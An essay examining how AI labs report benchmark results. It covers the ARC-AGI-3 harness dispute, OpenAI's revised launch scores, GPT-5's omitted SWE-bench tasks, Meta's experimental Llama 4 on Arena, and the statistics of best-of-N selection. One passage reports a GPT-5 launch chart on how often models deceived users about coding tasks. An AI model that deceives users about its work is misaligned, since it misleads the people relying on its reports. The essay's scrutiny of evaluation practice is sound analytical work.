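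OpenAI examined the official harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

ARC Prize's provider adapter changes both features. It keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old messages instead of dropping them. Neither change gives the model any information about the games. When OpenAI made the same two changes for its July experiment on the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

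ARC Prize later ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

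With the adapter, Astra scores 96.7% at the "none" effort setting, 34 points higher than at maximum effort with the standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, because the model can keep its conclusions instead of working them out again.

The table also shows a small case of selective reporting. OpenAI's launch page gives each model's best score at any effort level, and 99.9% is the highest of the six adapter results. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch had 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort. The difference hardly matters so close to 100%, but picking the best score could matter on a harder benchmark. If six runs have the same true score and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 2.5 points too high on average.

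### Which number describes Astra?

OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and runs them that way in its own products, so a test that removes the reasoning measures a product it doesn't sell. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are open to every customer, provided that the developer states the settings and the cost.

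The standard harness has the advantage of giving every model the same minimal interface. Chollet conceded that letting companies use their own settings creates "a potential parity issue", since one model may beat another through its maker's better software for managing long conversations. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write down. Researchers can read those notes to study how the model reached its answer, but the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

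The standard harness isn't perfectly neutral, though, because it removes a feature that some models depend on more than others. The Decoder also reported that it was unclear whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface offered. If so, the comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was already unfair to OpenAI.

Both numbers measure Astra together with a harness, because no model can play the games without one. The 99.9% is useful to customers, but the 62.7% is the better number for comparing models. OpenAI's launch table instead compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote said that Astra had used a different harness and that the changes did not target ARC-AGI-3. It did not say that the other models' scores came from the standard harness, and the page did not give the 62.7%.

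The mismatch makes Astra's gain over Sol look like 92 points. On the standard harness, the gain was 55 points. With OpenAI's settings for both models, it was about 62, but that figure relies on Sol's 38.3% from July, which came from a different set of games. The gain is very large in every comparison, so OpenAI had little need to use the inflated one.

The comparison with Claude is less reliable. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% for Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in OpenAI's table. TNW mentions that Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness by Nvidia. The Strands result is the vendor's own, and the vendor doesn't specify which games it covers, so it shouldn't count as equal to ARC Prize's test of Astra. Still, it suggests that much of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 came from the software around them.

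ARC Prize's testing policy, ARC Prize *Verified*, now says the foundation will report results from the two harnesses separately and label each one. The foundation hasn't fully done this. Its *Results* page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release without naming the harness, so GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-5.6's 7.78% appear in the same column. Between September and mid-November 2026, six releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored over 96% in that column. The headline score can no longer distinguish them, which is another reason to keep publishing the standard score.

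### Scores that move after the launch

Small settings can affect a score almost as much as a whole harness. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on attacks against recently discovered flaws in Google's Chrome browser. It first reported 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold difference. A footnote explained that Sol had repeatedly hit the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that it scored 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits. Astra's score was a little over three times that figure.

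Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had changed several scores on the launch page since the afternoon of the release. TNW counted five altered metrics in its summary. OpenAI raised Sol's score in the table from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher score used a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

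OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Fable's fall of almost ten points is larger than that, but the test is small. Most of the percentages OpenAI gave for this tier fit a set of 41 problems. If the set is that size, Fable solved four fewer problems, and Astra's 98% means it missed one.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical. They used the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves, and complained that OpenAI had published almost no details of the hallucination test. Not all the changes fit that description, since raising Sol's score made Astra's advance look smaller, and two of Anthropic's health scores also went up. The more basic problem is that OpenAI changed published results without telling readers. Two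 people who copied the same result at lunchtime and in the evening could both quote OpenAI correctly but have different numbers.

### Omitted tasks and badly drawn charts

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified and called it state of the art. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier, and OpenAI's state-of-the-art claim depended on 23 problems that were missing from its score.

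OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks. A score of 74.9% on those means that it solved about 357. If the other 23 count as failures, the score is

0.749 × 477 / 500 ≈ 71.5%

which puts GPT-5 three points behind Opus 4.1. But 71.5% is a worst case. If GPT-5 had solved all 23, its score would have been 76.1%. To draw level with Opus 4.1, it needed to solve about 15 of them, or two thirds, a lower rate than it achieved on the rest.

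Whether the omission was fair depends on why OpenAI made it. Beneath its chart, the company wrote that solutions to the 23 problems "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", but in a note further down it wrote that the problems "could not run" there. If even a correct fix failed on OpenAI's computers, no model could have solved those problems, and counting them as failures would penalise GPT-5 for a fault in the testing equipment. OpenAI also listed all 23 tasks by name, so other people could run them.

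Other testers also had trouble running all 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch uses 484. Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500, which shows that the full set could be run with enough effort. An independent test by Vals AI put GPT-5 in first place, 3.8% ahead of the previous leader, Claude Sonnet 4. This supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was very good at the benchmark, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-5 beat Opus 4.1.

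The sensible conclusion in August 2025 was that the two models were tied. A lead of 0.4 points is two tasks out of 500, fewer than a tenth of the number OpenAI left out. The prompting also differed, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short instruction to check its solutions thoroughly. OpenAI said the same instruction had not helped o3.

Scores reported to a decimal place overstated the benchmark's precision. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each problem. It found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Many had tests so narrow that they rejected correct fixes. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark.

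Even so, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026, which allows only 15 failures. If Vals AI used the same tasks and tests, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the flawed problems. Perhaps the flaws were less serious than OpenAI's reviewers thought, or the benchmark's maintainers had repaired some of them. Opus 5's training data may also have included the expected fixes, since the software projects are public. In that case, a near-perfect score would be weaker evidence of programming ability than it appears.

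In a cruder case, OpenAI's launch presentation for GPT-5 included charts with bars whose heights didn't match their numbers. In the SWE-bench chart, the bar for GPT-5 without reasoning, at 52.8%, was taller than the bar for o3, at 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, an older model that had scored 30.8%. Another chart, on how often models deceived users about coding tasks, gave GPT-5 a rate of 50.0% but a shorter bar than o3, at 47.4%. The written announcement gave GPT-5's correct rate, 16.5%.

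Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "mega chart screwup". It was probably careless rather than deliberate, because the wrong deception figure made GPT-5 look three times worse than it was. Viewers noticed the errors in the bars within minutes because the numbers were printed on them. The 23 missing tasks were harder to spot and had more effect on which company could claim the record.

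### What developers would have to disclose

Most of the information readers needed about these launches was available. OpenAI named the 23 missing tasks, mentioned Astra's harness in a footnote and included the lower score for o3 in its chart. Readers were misled mainly because the test conditions appeared separately from the comparisons they affected. When a condition changes which model comes first, the developer should print that condition beside the score.

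When a developer announces a score, it should describe the test-time compute used by giving the effort level, the number of attempts and the cost per task. It should also state whether customers can buy the version it tested, a question that came up again when Meta submitted a special version of Llama 4 to Arena. If the developer funded the benchmark or had access to the answers, it should disclose that in the same announcement.

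A launch table should name the harness behind each score, including competitors' scores. If only one model used a better harness, the developer should also give that model's score with the standard harness. Epoch AI points out that prompts, software and grading all involve choices that can affect a result, and no footnote can describe them all. Publishing the test code would show most of what a footnote leaves out.

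OpenAI's disclosure of the tasks omitted from GPT-5's score was close to adequate. It lacked only the range of possible scores, from 71.5% to 76.1%, which would have made it immediately clear that GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 was uncertain. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI has suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A dated list of changes at the bottom of the page would be enough.

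The choice of benchmarks is the hardest to fix this way. A developer would have to list every benchmark it ran, including those with disappointing results, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Naming the benchmarks before testing the model would be more convincing. A simpler option is for the developer to report the same benchmarks at every launch and explain any it drops, so that a benchmark can't disappear just because the new model did badly on it.

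## What did the Llama 4 launch show about rankings based on public votes?

On Arena, the public writes the questions and picks the better answers, so a developer can't choose a convenient benchmark or leave out awkward tasks, but it can choose which model to submit. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download, and the version it released ranked 30 places lower.

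### What happened in April 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025, with weights that anyone could download. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), described Maverick as the best model in its class at handling both text and images. The post also reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. The score put that version in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

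The wording was accurate but easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported the second place as Maverick's and then had to add a correction. Others noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Llama 4*, traced the difference to the experimental version and called the advertised results "fake". That is too strong, because real visitors voted for the experimental version, but the newsletter had reason to complain that Meta hadn't released the model behind its main result.

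Arena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the votes, with the questions and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena promised to update its policies and to test the downloadable version, which was 32nd on the leaderboard by 12 April. According to AINews, several older models did better, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

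Maverick's fall from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality. The gaps between models were often tiny, as The Decoder pointed out, and the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's popular Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick was competitive, though not the second-best model. It scored 49 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which doesn't use votes, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point behind GPT-4o.

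The experimental version fell from second to fifth when Arena applied "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as the length and formatting of answers. This suggests that length and formatting explain part of its high ranking, but it would probably have fallen further if they had been its only advantages. The rest of its lead may have come from a friendlier tone or from better answers.

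Meta also claimed that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) at once. Arena's voters could not test this because the site limited questions to 12,000 characters, or a few thousand tokens. Fiction.live tested how well models understood long stories, and both Llama 4 models did poorly. At 120,000 tokens, Scout's accuracy was 15.6% and Maverick's was 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

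### How Meta explained the result

According to AINews, Meta told TechCrunch that the experimental model was "a chat optimized version we experimented with". The German technology site heise online, in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, found a similar reply to The Verge evasive. But it also noted that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's claim was therefore true and probably within the rules, but it misled readers who assumed that a score in a launch post belonged to the model being launched.

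Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks' test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on online services that were still setting the models up. Technical problems did affect some early results. Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after accepting a multiple-choice answer format it had previously marked wrong. But such problems can't explain the gap on Arena, because the two scores belonged to different models.

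In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted to the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks (the interview is summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He said Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation.

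LeCun's statement is important because he was a senior insider, but it is probably second-hand, since he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on an alternative to them. His account matches what Meta's own post disclosed about Arena. He apparently meant other benchmarks too, but The Decoder's summary doesn't name any. His statement doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because using a different model for each benchmark is a separate offence from training on the test questions.

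### How many versions did Meta test?

At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested far more than one unreleased model on Arena. The paper combined several datasets covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers, and concluded that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies.

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclosed this and explained that the study began when Cohere noticed that Arena was showing Cohere's model to visitors less often than closed models from other companies. Cohere had a commercial reason to find fault with Arena, but it also had data on its own models that most outsiders lacked.

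Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them by asking the site's anonymous models who they were. They collected 5,864 comparisons this way between January and March 2025. Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions shouldn't have affected the ranking. The researchers counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, bringing its total to 43.

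Models can give the wrong answer when asked who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, for example, answered that they were ChatGPT. The evidence is weak for seven of Meta's 27 models, which were each identified from only one to four answers. Without those seven, Meta would still have had 20, twice as many as Google. Arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

The count shows that Meta had plenty of opportunity to choose, but it doesn't prove that Meta picked the best of 27 and published its score. The researchers never saw the private scores, and Meta was preparing more than one Llama 4 model, so the 27 were probably not all candidates for the same place.

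### What picking the best variant does to a score

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each variant's observed score is its true score plus some luck, because a different set of visitors would have voted differently. If the standard error is 10 points, about two thirds of the scores will fall within 10 points of the truth, but a few will be much higher. The developer sees all 27 and publishes the highest. On average, that score will be too high by

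excess = σ × m(N)

where σ is the standard error and m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws m is about 2.0, so the published score is about 20 points too high, although no variant is better than the others.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess with a standard error of 10 points (about 1,200 votes each) | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
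|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

The first few variants add most of the excess. Going from 20 variants to 50 adds only about 3 points. Collecting more votes on each variant reduces the excess in every row.

A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons, an advantage a user would hardly notice. But the top models on the leaderboard are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th. That is a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place if the models are evenly spaced, so 20 points of luck could move a model about seven places. Arena gave every model its own rank, without ties, so even a small and uncertain lead counted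 as a higher place.

Hays and colleagues also proved that a developer can improve its chance of coming first by openly submitting copies of a model that is already in contention, because each copy gets another chance at the top spot. Their proof assumes that voters behave exactly as Arena's statistical model requires, so the problem doesn't depend on careless or dishonest voting.

New votes reduce the excess because a variant that was lucky in the first votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. If Arena discards the old votes, the 20-point excess disappears, on average. If it keeps them and adds the same number of new ones, the excess falls to 10 points.

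The calculation changes when some variants really are better than others. Suppose a developer tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck adds a standard error of about 6 points, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6²), or about 21 points. The best observed score will be about 47 points above the family's average. About 43 of those points are real, and only the other 4 would disappear if the variant were scored on fresh votes.

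"Real" here means only that visitors prefer this variant. They may prefer it because it reasons better, or because it flatters them and uses emoticons. Most of the 30-place gap between the two Mavericks is probably real in this sense, since luck could explain only about seven places and Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation. More votes for that version would have confirmed that people liked it, without showing how good the released version was.

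Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem, although they don't use votes. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of 173 models, on which two models tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high, because models at the top of any ranking tend to have been lucky with the questions. The record on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the luck comes from which questions the test includes.

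Private testing is often a minor problem compared with ordinary statistical uncertainty. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, looked at 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on fixed benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming its developer had done no private testing.

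Yang and Chen also found that 27 related variants can have the same effect as only 5 to 19 independent ones. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so testing another partly repeats the last test. This correction matters less on Arena, where each variant collects its own votes on its own questions, so the luck in their scores is closer to independent.

### Is the gain 50 points or 11?

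Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and found that a developer with 20 variants could raise its best score by about 50 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated a gain of about 11 points, even with 50 variants and 3,000 votes per variant. The estimates differ mainly because the two groups asked different questions.

Arena simulated identical variants, so its 11-point gain came entirely from luck. The 50-point simulation used variants with different true scores. Gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points in their scores, and random error over 3,000 votes produces a spread of only about 6. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from differences the researchers had assumed. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation mixed real differences with random error, and that helping to select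 the best model "is part of a benchmark's job!"

The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone can raise a score. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculated a gain of 17.7 points from picking the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Their approximate formula overestimates the gain for so few variants, and the exact average is about 14 points. Visitors can also declare a tie, which makes the scores less noisy than the formula assumes and may explain some of the remaining difference from Arena's figure of 11.

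Arena was also responding to a larger claimed gain of 100 points. The paper's main text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box still gives about 100 for ten. The 50-point figure is better treated as an illustration too, because nobody outside the companies knows how much their private variants differ.

The researchers got a little evidence from live experiments. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

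Chance can explain the 17-point gap between the copies, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. LMArena was right to complain that the authors had at first left these margins out. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 38-point gap. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, that gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other. One pair can't show how much versions typically differ, but it makes gains well above 11 points plausible.

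LMArena is therefore right that most of a 50-point gain would not be a measurement error. But it also argued that any non-trivial boost "has to come from substantial model improvements". That doesn't follow, because choosing one of 27 existing variants improves none of them. A developer with one submission lists a typical member of its model family, while a developer with 27 lists the one that voters like best. In another of the researchers' simulations, a weaker family overtook a stronger one in this way. Readers who treat the ranking as a comparison of two companies' abilities can therefore be misled, even if both scores are accurate.

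### Did the large companies get special treatment?

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

The comparison with Cohere is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues said that Cohere had never tested privately before their study and that its variants were part of their experiments. The number shows that a company could get access by asking, but it had to know that it could ask. The researchers found no private models from academic labs, and Cohere learned about the testing of multiple variants only after contacting Arena in November 2024. In the same reply, Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer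 may test several variants, which suggests the older policy had not made this clear. The evidence points more to unequal knowledge of the rules than to deliberate favouritism.

The companies also received unequal amounts of data. A developer that runs its own model can keep every question that Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena accused them of undercounting the share that went to open models, which it put at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure, now 8.9%, covers only models with fully open licences. The paper lists a separate 29.7% for models such as Llama and Gemma, which have public weights but restrictive licences. The two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number, so by either count closed models received about 60% of the data.

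The researchers found that a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka passed 3.3%. These figures need more caution because they are each company's highest daily rates, from samples of 100 to 200 comparisons. OpenAI's peak came on 28 February 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.5, and Arena deliberately showed new models more often. Arena also says that it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy them. Its statistics correct for how often each model appears, so the extra appearances shouldn't bias the scores, but they do give the leading companies more questions to learn from.

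To find out how useful those questions are, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
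| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena objected that the result doesn't apply to the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes. The objection is correct about the size of the gain. ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do, but a model trained on Arena data could score better with GPT-4o as the judge than with human voters. Some gain on the real leaderboard is still believable, because Arena's visitors repeat questions. Of the questions that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January.

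Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models had adapted to Arena without becoming better in general. MMLU is a poor test of general improvement here, because it measures knowledge, and this kind of training mainly changes how a model answers. Someone who uses a chatbot much as Arena's visitors do might find the third model really better.

### What Arena has changed since

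Singh and colleagues ended with five recommendations. By 30 April 2026, when Arena last updated its policy, it had fully adopted one of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, and let nobody withdraw one | Not adopted. The developer gets the results privately and can withdraw an anonymous model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. Every developer may test several, as far as Arena has room |
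| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model because it is no longer available, or because newer or cheaper models have overtaken it |
| Choose pairings to reduce the uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can favour new and leading ones |
| Publish a full list of retired models | Adopted |

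The list of retired models addresses a well-founded complaint. The researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Dropping models can distort a ranking because visitors' questions change. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model retired in between would have had little chance to be tested on them. The case for retiring equal shares of closed and other models is weaker, because Arena had retired 80% of closed models and 88% to 89% of the others, a noticeable but not huge difference.

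Arena also made two changes that weren't on the list. A developer that wants a ranking before its model is public must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the right one. The written confirmation addresses what Meta did, since Meta could not have truthfully confirmed this for the experimental Maverick.

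The other change is the "preliminary" label on scores from private testing. In 2025 LMArena had planned to use it only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule applies the label to all privately tested models until they have "enough" fresh votes, without giving a number. The label should guard reasonably well against scores inflated by luck, provided that people notice it. But a developer can still announce a preliminary first place on launch day, when the score gets the most attention.

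Neither change affects a developer that tests 27 variants and releases the exact variant that voters like best. Arena defended this practice in its first response to the paper, which The Decoder reported. It wrote that if private testing helps developers suit "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing", and stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this missed the point, because the developer could still choose its best score and leave the others unpublished.

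Publishing every private score would be the most complete remedy, but developers might then stop testing unfinished models on Arena. That would be a loss for visitors, who enjoy trying them, and for Arena, which now has outside investors and paying customers. A limit of three variants would be easier to accept but less effective. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of three equal variants would still score about 8 points too high, compared with 20 for the best of 27. Fresh votes would remove more of this excess than a limit would. The limit would mainly help by giving large and small developers more similar chances to find out what voters like.

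Hays and colleagues proposed another rule. Each developer would rank its own models. If the votes put one of them above a model that the developer had ranked higher, both would get the lower of the two scores. Submitting a copy of a model would then be almost useless, because if the copy ranked second got lucky, Arena would lower its score to that of the first. The proposal covers models shown publicly on the leaderboard, so Arena would have to extend it to private tests to prevent what the researchers suspected Meta of doing.

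Willison asked for something simpler, a footnote beside each leading model that gives the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of those it didn't release. Yang and Chen likewise suggested that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they settled on the set before seeing any benchmark results. Arena runs its private tests, so it already knows how many variants each developer has submitted, but that number doesn't show whether the developer built later variants in response to earlier scores.

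## Why do launches disappoint when the model has improved?

A new model can be better than the one it replaces and still disappoint people. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, mainly because of how the company had promoted and released it. A year later, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made no progress on a widely read index until the index changed.

### What users met when GPT-5 came out

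In February 2025 Sam Altman described the coming GPT-5 fairly modestly, as a single system that would combine OpenAI's two lines of models and adjust how long it thought before answering. By the launch on 7 August he was promising more, comparing GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert on any subject. The long wait had also raised hopes. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from launch day, recalled that many people had expected the model in 2024. OpenAI had since released GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, but apparently thought none of them good enough to be called GPT-5.

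In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a group of models behind a router, a program that decides which model should handle each request. Altman had promised the router in February, but according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, it broke down immediately. Altman said that it had been out of action for much of a day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", presumably because hard questions were going to a model that didn't reason before answering. Testers usually connect to a model directly and choose how much it reasons, so the fault didn't affect their scores, and GPT-5 could have done excellently in their tests while giving users poor answers that day.

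OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users missed GPT-4o, which they had found warmer. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes one user's complaint of having "literally lost my only friend overnight" and mentions that GPT-5 was compared to an "overworked secretary". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

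A week after the launch Altman told reporters, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." He said the company had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight when so many people depend on it. He was talking about the rollout and did not concede that the model was weak, though headlines shortened his remark to an admission that the launch had failed. Better benchmark scores would not have helped the people who wanted GPT-4o back.

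### Was GPT-5 a smaller advance than GPT-4?

OpenAI soon fixed the router, but many people still thought GPT-5 showed that AI progress was slowing. To check this, Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Few benchmarks suit all three models, because most of those on which GPT-3 had scored at all were nearly saturated by 2025. By then, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, and its smaller o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval. So for each period Epoch chose different well-known benchmarks on which the older model had scored poorly. It found large gains in both periods.

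The choice of benchmarks makes that result less surprising than it sounds. A benchmark that was hard for the old model leaves plenty of room for improvement, and benchmarks often become well known just as new models start to solve them. Epoch called its approach naive and the selection subjective. On three benchmarks, however, Epoch had no scores for the original GPT-4 and had to use later, improved versions, so GPT-5's true gains were probably larger.

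The time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation group METR, allows a more direct comparison. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. By Epoch's figures, the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The second increase was smaller, but it also took less time. About 33 months separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, and about 29 separated GPT-4 from GPT-5. The average doubling time is

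months between releases / log₂(growth factor)

which gives 33 / 5.17, or 6.4 months, for the earlier period and 29 / 4.64, or 6.2 months, for the later one. The pace was practically the same. The estimates behind these figures are rough, and a horizon at 50% success doesn't show whether a model is reliable enough for work, but they give no sign of a slowdown.

Most users didn't experience the 25-fold increase all at once. METR put GPT-4's horizon at about five minutes, o3's at about an hour and a half and GPT-5's at a little over two and a quarter hours. Someone who had been using o3 since April therefore got an increase of about half. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose quickly before GPT-5, from 137 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 147 for o3 seven months later. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and August 2025, GPT-5 would have looked far more impressive.

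Few people who had used only the free version of ChatGPT had tried a reasoning model, so GPT-5 could be a large improvement for them if the router sent their question to the right model. Altman said after the launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. In the subtitle of the post *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the release "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

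Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* blamed expectations for the story that AI had hit a wall. It said GPT-4 had made such an impression because it was good enough for companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley to build into their products, while GPT-3.5 had been little more than a proof of concept. People remember a gain that makes a tool usable more than an equally large gain in a tool they already use, so GPT-5 might have seemed a smaller advance than GPT-4 even if every measure had shown the same progress.

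### The case that people were right to be disappointed

Epoch compared GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier models, but many reviewers wanted to know whether it was better than its competitors, and those results were much less impressive. Wildeford noted that GPT-5 scored about the same as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on GPQA's science questions, and didn't beat Grok 4 on either of two ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Its lead on Deep Research Bench, which tests online research, was within the margin of error. It did advance on FrontierMath, but only in line with the existing trend.

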